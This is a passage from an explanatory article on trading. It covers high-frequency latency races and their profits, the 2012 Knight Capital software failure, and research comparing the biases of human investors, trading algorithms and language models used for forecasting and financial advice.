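The sum is small for most savers. A fund that replaces its whole portfolio once a year trades twice its assets, so at this rate the races cost it about one basis point a year. AIEQ, the AI-run ETF that traded 23 times its assets in 2024, would have paid about 12 basis points. Electronic trading has also lowered trading costs overall, so investors probably pay less than they did when people made the markets on exchange floors.

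The researchers estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in these races in share markets worldwide. This estimate is much less certain than the London ones because it is extrapolated from nine weeks of data on one exchange. It ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together messages must be to count as a race.

The London data are eleven years old, but firms still seem to race. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, finds orders arriving within microseconds of each other and treats races as the leading explanation. It can't confirm this, because the exchange's public data leave out the failed attempts.

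### Being faster than the others

Race profits are only part of what these firms earn. *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) measured the trading revenue of 16 high-frequency firms in 25 large Swedish shares from 2010 to 2014. Its data came from Sweden's regulator and name the trader on each side of every transaction. The dollar figures below use the exchange rate at the end of 2014.

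| | Median firm | Firm at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio | 1.61 | 11.1 |
| Alpha, four-factor model | 9% a year | 89% a year |
| Revenue per day | 6,990 kronor (about $900) | 61,354 kronor (about $7,900) |

A Sharpe ratio of 11.1 is far above that of any mutual fund or AI-driven fund discussed so far. At that ratio, eight trading days are enough to reach a t-statistic of 2.

These figures somewhat overstate the firms' performance. They leave out operating costs, although public accounts from five such firms show that 27% to 65% of trading revenue remained as profit. The sample also excludes nine firms that traded too little to qualify, some of which may have failed. The alphas, unlike the Sharpe ratios, also depend on an estimate of each firm's capital, which Baron and colleagues took to be the largest position it ever held.

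High-frequency trading is also the clearest example of profiting from many small bets. Virtu, one of the firms in the Swedish sample, told investors before its stock market listing that it had lost money on just one of 1,238 trading days, even though its chief executive said that only 51% to 52% of its trades were profitable. A firm that is right 51.5% of the time on independent bets of equal size would lose money about that rarely if it made about 11,000 bets a day.

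Revenue was heavily concentrated in the fastest firms. After allowing for differences in how the firms traded, Baron and colleagues estimate that a firm outside the five fastest earned 10,894 kronor a day. Being among the five added 15,451, and being the fastest of all added another 24,639:

10,894 + 15,451 + 24,639 = 50,984 kronor

or nearly five times as much as a slower firm.

A firm's revenue depended on its speed rank among competitors. Once the researchers accounted for rank, a firm's reaction time in microseconds had no statistically significant effect on its revenue. This makes sense if the first firm to react takes all the profit. The fastest firm needed about 62 microseconds to react in 2010 and about 10 in 2014, so a firm that led in 2010 and stayed at that speed would have lost to the new leader in 2014.

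The fastest firms earned more in total because they reached more trading opportunities. They did not clearly earn more per krona traded, so their higher total profits are not evidence that they were better at judging what a share is worth.

Better staff might make a firm both faster and more profitable, even if speed itself doesn't raise profits. To check, the researchers looked at two occasions when the Stockholm exchange offered faster connections to computers housed in its data centre. Afterwards, firms that had moved up the speed ranking improved their revenue more than firms that had moved down. Only seven firms changed rank, so the test is suggestive at best.

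Competition did not eliminate these profits. Over the five years, new firms entered and reaction times fell, but the industry's total revenue in these shares rose slightly. Prices still go out of date after rivals install fast connections, and the first firm to react can still profit, whereas published stock-picking patterns become less profitable as rivals copy them.

### What the large trading firms earn now

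The biggest electronic trading firms report more revenue than these races could produce. Jane Street had record net trading revenue of $16.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Chinese news report *美量化巨头被曝，单月巨亏150亿美元* (财联社, 2026). Its rival Hudson River Trading took in a record $11.4 billion in the second quarter, according to *Hudson River Trading第二季度交易收入达到创纪录的114亿美元* (东方财富网, 2026).

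In a single quarter, Jane Street made about three times what all firms together are estimated to make in a year from speed races in the world's share markets. The estimate is old and leaves out futures, bonds, currencies and options, but the gap is so wide that most of Jane Street's money probably comes from other sources, such as ordinary market making and positions held for longer.

In July 2026, Jane Street lost about $15 billion, its first losing month in ten years. 中财网's *Jane Street七月巨亏150亿 暴露对冲基金风险* (2026) attributes the loss to long-term bets on the direction of prices, which go beyond a market maker's usual business. One was an investment in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had borrowed heavily to buy AI-related shares. Trading speed does not protect a firm from a fall in the price of shares it plans to hold for months.

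Even after the loss, Jane Street's net trading revenue for the year exceeded $40 billion, according to 中财网, though 财联社 gives that figure for the previous twelve months. The total combines revenue from speed, market making and ordinary investment, so it can't be used to measure what each earns.

### Why the advantage stays with a few firms

A fund manager can't add a little high-frequency trading to an ordinary portfolio, mainly because the strategy can absorb only a small amount of money. The winner of a race gets only the shares on offer at the old price, however much money it has. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that all latency races in British shares were worth about £60 million a year. A pension fund with £10 billion would need £100 million to raise its annual return by one percentage point, which is more than it could earn by winning every race. In Sweden, the high-frequency firms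 together earned about 166,000 kronor ($21,000) a day from the 25 shares in early 2010.

The equipment is also expensive. Firms send prices between cities by microwave, lease undersea cables, and rent space in exchanges' data centres and on nearby rooftops. They have to pay the people who build these systems, too. Jane Street paid its staff an average of $2.7 million each in 2025, according to *Jane Street's UK pay* (McMurray, 2026).

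The software that wins races has little in common with the AI tools sold to savers. Its rule can be as simple as buying on one exchange when the price has risen on another. Engineers focus on running that rule faster, and some build it directly into hardware. *C++ Design Patterns for Low-latency Applications Including High-frequency Trading* (2023) cites a study of one share on a German exchange, in which a 1% longer delay was associated with a 0.9% higher likelihood that the available orders would change to the trader's disadvantage. A language model that answered in half a second would take more than 10,000 times as long as the median margin in the London races, and the agents in Alpha Arena received new prices only every two or three minutes.

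Machine learning may still help these firms with slower decisions. Only about half of the 16 firms in Sweden reacted at close to the fastest speeds, and Baron and colleagues suggest that others used their computing power to interpret news and the flow of orders.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Fast trading systems also make mistakes quickly. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program nearly bankrupted Knight Capital, an American broker and market maker that then handled about a tenth of trading in American shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes the failure.

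Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the old function's on-off setting, so orders meant for the new function switched on the old one on that server. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that tracked when an order was complete, and had never retested the old function. The server therefore kept sending orders for shares that the customers had already received.

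Knight's trading system made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. A clerk who repeated a wrong order every ten seconds would have made 270 trades in that time. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed $3.15 billion of shares it had sold short. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million.

Knight had chances to prevent this. Its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the old function before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account holding the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no software stopped the trading when it passed that limit. The SEC concluded that without proper controls, the speed of automated trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

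The SEC fined Knight Capital $12 million, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). A group of investors rescued the firm, which later merged with Getco, another high-frequency trader, according to Finextra's *knight capital reaches 12m sec settlement over it meltdown*.

Knight's faulty server was filling customers' orders, not racing for stale quotes, but firms that race run the same risk for very small rewards. The winners of all the races that Aquilina and colleagues measured in London earned a combined total of about $200,000 a day. At that rate, they would need about nine years to earn what Knight lost that morning.

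## Emotional discipline in people and in machines

Knight's server kept trading through losses that would have alarmed any human trader. Yet lack of emotion is one of the most common arguments for letting machines invest, because a program can't panic in a crash or grow attached to a share. The argument holds only if emotions cost people money and programs don't make the same mistakes for other reasons. Even then, an investor who stops making mistakes should expect to roughly match the market, not beat it.

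### What frequent trading costs households

*Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (Barber and Odean, 2000) examined the accounts of 66,465 households at a large American discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The last column of the table shows what $10,000 would have become over six years at each rate of return.

| | Return a year | $10,000 after six years |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 17.9% | $26,900 |
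| Average household | 16.4% | $24,900 |
| Households that traded most | 11.4% | $19,100 |

The average household replaced 75% of its shares each year. It favoured small, cheap companies and shares that swing more than the market, so its predicted return under a factor model was higher than the market's. After an adjustment for this style, the average household trailed by 3.7% a year and the most active fifth by 10.3%, according to CXO Advisory's digest of the study.

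Barber and Odean suggest that overconfidence explains the heavy trading. Overconfidence is a mistaken belief about one's own judgement rather than an emotion, and a program without emotions can also trade too much, as several agents did in Alpha Arena.

### Selling winners and keeping losers

Investors who show the disposition effect sell winners too early and hold losers too long, as if the price they paid were a guide to when to sell. That price usually has no bearing on how the share will perform.

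Liaudinskas, in *Rationality and Disposition Effect in Algorithmic Trading*, looked for this habit in both people and programs, using trades on the Copenhagen stock exchange in 2016 and 2017. The exchange gives automated traders a separate type of account, so he could tell the two apart. His main comparison covers 126 people and 52 algorithms that traded about equally often, most of them for large international banks. He assumed that each trader started the day with no shares and calculated

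disposition effect = share of gains realised − share of losses realised

where realising a gain or loss means closing the position. Take a person who was €1,000 ahead on some shares and €1,000 behind on others. At the average rates, this person would have realised €220 of the gains by the end of the day, but only €140 of the losses. An algorithm would have realised €320 and €300. Before rounding, the gap was 8.9 percentage points for people and 2.0 for algorithms, and the algorithms' gap was not statistically different from zero.

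People can have good reasons to sell winners, such as preventing one share from dominating a portfolio. Traders who rebalance this way usually sell only part of a holding, so Liaudinskas repeated the test using only positions that traders had closed completely. People still showed the effect, but algorithms didn't.

He then used the weather to test whether mood contributes to the disposition effect. On mornings that were colder than usual for the city and time of year, the human traders' disposition effect was 8.5 points after the first hour of trading, compared with 7.0 on warmer mornings. The algorithms' behaviour did not change, which makes it unlikely that something in the market caused the difference. But the temperature effect was gone by 10:45, and none of the other seven weather measures he tried had a reliable effect, so this is modest evidence for a link with mood.

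Of the 146 algorithms in the full data, 25 consistently sold winners faster than losers, because they bet that recent price moves would reverse. The table shows average daily profits.

| | Sold winners faster | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | about €1,300 | about €900 |
| Human traders | about −€700 | about −€90 |

Selling winners early was part of a profitable strategy for these algorithms, but it was associated with larger losses for people, though those who did it may also have been worse traders in other ways. People without the habit still made no money, since their €90 loss is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while algorithms without it made a profit. Emotional discipline therefore can't explain the whole difference between people and programs here.

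The algorithms' discipline also came from people. Liaudinskas thinks that most of the algorithms followed fixed rules, which programmers had written in advance, when they had time to think and no money at stake. Investors can also commit to rules in advance without AI, and he cites an experiment in which people who could set automatic sales showed less of the disposition effect. A program that learns from data, however, could pick up human habits from it.

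### Investors before and after automated advice

*The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019) followed clients of an Indian brokerage who began using its automated adviser. This adviser worked with individual shares, unlike the robo-advisers that spread savings over index funds. It took the client's existing holdings, could add others from a list of up to 15 widely traded shares, and used past data to calculate the mix with the best balance between return and volatility. The client could then make all the trades with one click.

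In a working paper, D’Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2018) report that the benefits depended on how many companies a client had held shares in beforehand. Clients with shares in fewer than five diversified more, and their portfolios became less volatile and performed better relative to the market. Clients with shares in more than ten traded more and paid more in fees, but their average performance did not improve.

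The arithmetic of diversification explains much of this pattern. Suppose every share has a volatility of 40% and a correlation of 0.3 with every other share. A portfolio split equally among three shares has a volatility of about 29%, and one split among twelve has about 24%. Going from twelve shares to twenty-four lowers it by only one more percentage point, so the clients who already owned many companies had little to gain from the tool.

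The tool reduced the disposition effect in all groups. It also reduced trend chasing, which is buying shares because they have recently risen, and the rank effect, which is the tendency to trade the best and worst performers in a portfolio and ignore the rest. None of the three biases disappeared. Part of the improvement was automatic, since the tool's recommendations didn't depend on what the client had paid for a share.

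People may start using such a tool just when they have decided to invest more carefully, which would make the tool look more useful than it is. To address this, D'Acunto and his co-authors looked at days when the brokerage's human advisers phoned clients to promote it. They compared clients who answered and used the tool during the call with clients who didn't pick up, and the results held. This removes much of the problem but not all of it, because clients who answered still chose whether to try the tool.

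### People against software in a laboratory

*Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction* (Das, Hanson and colleagues, 2001) reports the first experiment in which people and software agents traded with each other in the same market. The IBM researchers used the system found on most exchanges, in which buyers and sellers can post prices at any time and a trade takes place when two prices meet.

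The agents followed two simple strategies. In one, a seller who must get at least $2.00 might add a 10% profit margin and ask for $2.20, then raise or lower the margin as other traders post prices and make deals. In the other, the agent estimates how likely other traders are to accept each possible price and picks the one with the highest expected gain.

*Studies of interactions between human traders and algorithmic trading systems*, a review published by the British government, reports that the agents beat the people in all six sessions. The people earned 87.6% of what they would have earned if every trade had taken place at the theoretical market price, while the agents earned 102.6%. The agents could exceed 100% because people sold to them too cheaply or paid them too much. This surprised the researchers, since people had come close to 100% in earlier markets without agents.

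The researchers had slowed the agents down to give people a chance to trade with them, but in five sessions an agent could still respond whenever anyone posted a price, so speed may have helped. The agents also won the one slower session, but a single session is weak evidence. The review describes a successful repeat of the experiment ten years later. The inventor of the profit-margin strategy co-wrote the review and took part in that repeat.

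The agents' lack of emotion probably doesn't explain their success. In the later experiments of *Why Robots Failed*, people sometimes beat agents that handled one order at a time but never beat those that handled several at once. Neither kind of agent had emotions, so the difference in results came from how they managed their orders.

### Language models that chase trends

Language models learn from text written by people, including a great deal of bad investment commentary. Chen, Green and colleagues tested whether this affects the models' forecasts in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2025). They took 1,283 contests from a website where people had ranked ten shares by expected return over the next week. They gave GPT-4o the previous twelve weekly returns of the same shares, without names, and asked it to rank the shares.

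Like people, GPT-4o ranked shares with the best recent returns highest, but it relied even more on the latest week. That week influenced its ranking more than ten times as much as the week before, compared with about three times for people. Over such short periods, shares that have just risen tend to fall back slightly, so higher-ranked shares tended to do worse afterwards than lower-ranked ones. GPT-4o showed the same pattern with returns from after its training ended, and with the same numbers relabelled as changes in companies' cash flow.

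Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4o up to ten years of a share's monthly returns and asked for a range that should contain the next month's return 80% of the time. The table compares the model's ranges with a simple rule based on the same past returns and with an older survey in which chief financial officers forecast the whole stock market.

| Source of the 80% range | Outcomes inside the range |
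|---|---|
| Chief financial officers | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 69% |
| Range that held the middle 80% of past returns | 78% |

GPT-4o was much less overconfident than the executives, although they had a different task, forecasting the market in a survey. But it did worse than a rule that anyone can apply in a spreadsheet. Returns were above its range 19% of the time and below it 11% of the time, when each figure should have been 10%, so an investor who only buys shares would have been surprised mainly by gains. Its average forecast was too optimistic, at 2.0% a month for shares that went on to earn 1.1%.

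Telling GPT-4o to avoid human biases made little difference. When given a summary of research on how investors chase trends, it relied about 30% less on the latest month in its forecasts of the whole market. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro made market forecasts similar to GPT-4o's.

All of these models are old, and newer ones may behave differently. *Machine Spirits* (2026) cites research in which more recent reasoning models valued assets by their fundamentals. In its own laboratory markets, where six agents traded over fifty periods, behaviour varied widely between models, so a bias found in one language model can't be assumed in others.

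### Following the crowd

Language models did better than people in a test of herding, which means ignoring one's own information to copy other traders. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve study, repeated a 2009 experiment with four language models in place of 32 finance professionals. Each trader receives a private signal about whether an asset is worth 100 or nothing. The signal is right 70% of the time. The trader also sees earlier traders' decisions, then buys, sells or stays out.

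In the first version of the experiment, participants always do best by following their own signal. In the second, the asset's value may not have changed, and the market maker who sets the price can't tell whether it has. The price therefore reacts too slowly to other people's trades, so following the crowd can be profitable.

| | Professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Followed their own signal, first version | 46% | 61% |
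| Followed their own signal, second version | 51% | 97% |
| Made the same trade whatever the signal, first version | 19% | 9% |
| Made the same trade whatever the signal, second version | 12% | 0% |

The models behind these averages differed widely. In a later presentation of the study, Hansen and Lee (2026) show that Llama 3 followed its signal 98% of the time in the first version, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Nova Pro did so less than 40% of the time, less often than the professionals. These two models often traded on one signal and did not trade on the other.

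Ignoring the crowd was sometimes a mistake. In one case from the second version, the price was 62 and most earlier traders had bought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored those trades and calculated that the asset was worth 70 after a white signal and 30 after a blue one, so it would buy on white and sell on blue. Including the earlier trades raised the expected values to 96 and 83, so buying was right in both cases. The models never herded in the second version's main test, although herding would have been profitable in 37% of their decisions. When given extra guidance on making the most profitable choice, they herded, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.80 to 14.95 in the experiment's currency. Some of that increase may have come from trading histories that offered more chances to profit from herding.

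The colours of the signals also affected the models' decisions. The models followed their signals 99% of the time when green meant good news and red meant bad news, but only 51% of the time when Hansen and Lee swapped the colours. After the swap, a quarter of the decisions were plain errors, such as selling on good news. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* similarly finds that details that don't affect the payoff change language models' investment recommendations.

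AI agents can make the same trade without copying one another. In DXRG's memecoin contest, many agents bought the same token at once. The agents in that contest shared one model, whereas Hansen and Lee's agents each had their own signal. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that no experiment has tested whether AI agents herd more in stressed markets, which is when human panic does the most damage.

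### Chatbot advice over a lifetime

Most households need advice on how much to save and how much risk to take more than they need share tips. For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write the questions they would ask a chatbot about spending and investing. They then simulated people's financial lives from age 22 to as late as 89. At each age, the researchers took a question from a survey respondent in similar circumstances, replaced the financial details with the simulated person's, sent it to GPT-5.2, and applied the advice.

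The advice was mostly sound. More than 99% of the simulated people invested in the stock market, mainly through diversified funds, and reduced their share of stocks after the age of 45. Nearly everyone over 30 built up substantial savings. Chatbots gave Carlin and his co-authors very different portfolios, full of well-known technology companies, probably because the researchers had asked for specific investments.

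GPT-5.2 handled changes in circumstances less well. After a job loss, it told people to cut their spending too sharply even if they had savings to live on, and it told retired people to spend too little. It also seldom recommended rebalancing a portfolio after prices moved. If someone has 60% in stocks and 40% in bonds, and stocks rise by half while bonds stay flat, stocks become 69% of the portfolio. Under standard theory, the person should then sell some stocks to bring the risk back down. When the researchers wrote more detailed questions themselves, the chatbot's advice on spending improved but its advice on rebalancing didn't.

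People also got different advice depending on how they asked. *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, an article by Vereckey from MIT's business school, reports that simulated people who used women's questions had about $50,000, or 4%, less at age 60 than those who used men's, because the chatbot recommended fewer stocks. About two-thirds of the difference came from what women and men asked, and the rest from the chatbot changing its answer when the researchers labelled the same question as a woman's. Holding fewer stocks also means less risk, so lower average wealth doesn't prove that the advice was worse. A gap of almost $100,000 between people with and without experience of asking AI for financial advice is harder to defend, because it came from lower recommended saving.

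The simulated people in this study always followed the chatbot's advice, but a real saver can ignore it during a crash and sell everything. The advice can prevent panic selling only if people keep following it when they are frightened, which the study did not test.

### The most that discipline can earn

The average household in Barber and Odean's data trailed the market by 1.5 percentage points a year, before adjusting for risk. An index fund charging 0.03% would have recovered nearly all of that gap. A tool charging AIEQ's fee of 0.75% would have recovered half of it, even if it had removed every mistake.

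The households that traded most could have gained 6.5 points a year by matching the market. If an AI tool had raised their return from 11.4% to 17%, its seller could truthfully have advertised an improvement of 5.6 points a year, but the customers would still have trailed the market by 0.9 points. The simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues has the same limit by design. Its individual shares can't improve the balance of risk and return that an index fund and bonds already offer, so even perfect advice could not have shown skill at picking shares.

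By Sharpe's arithmetic, a program can beat the market only if other investors lose to it, as the people in IBM's laboratory did. If automated advice persuaded most households to hold index funds, AI funds would have fewer careless traders to profit from.
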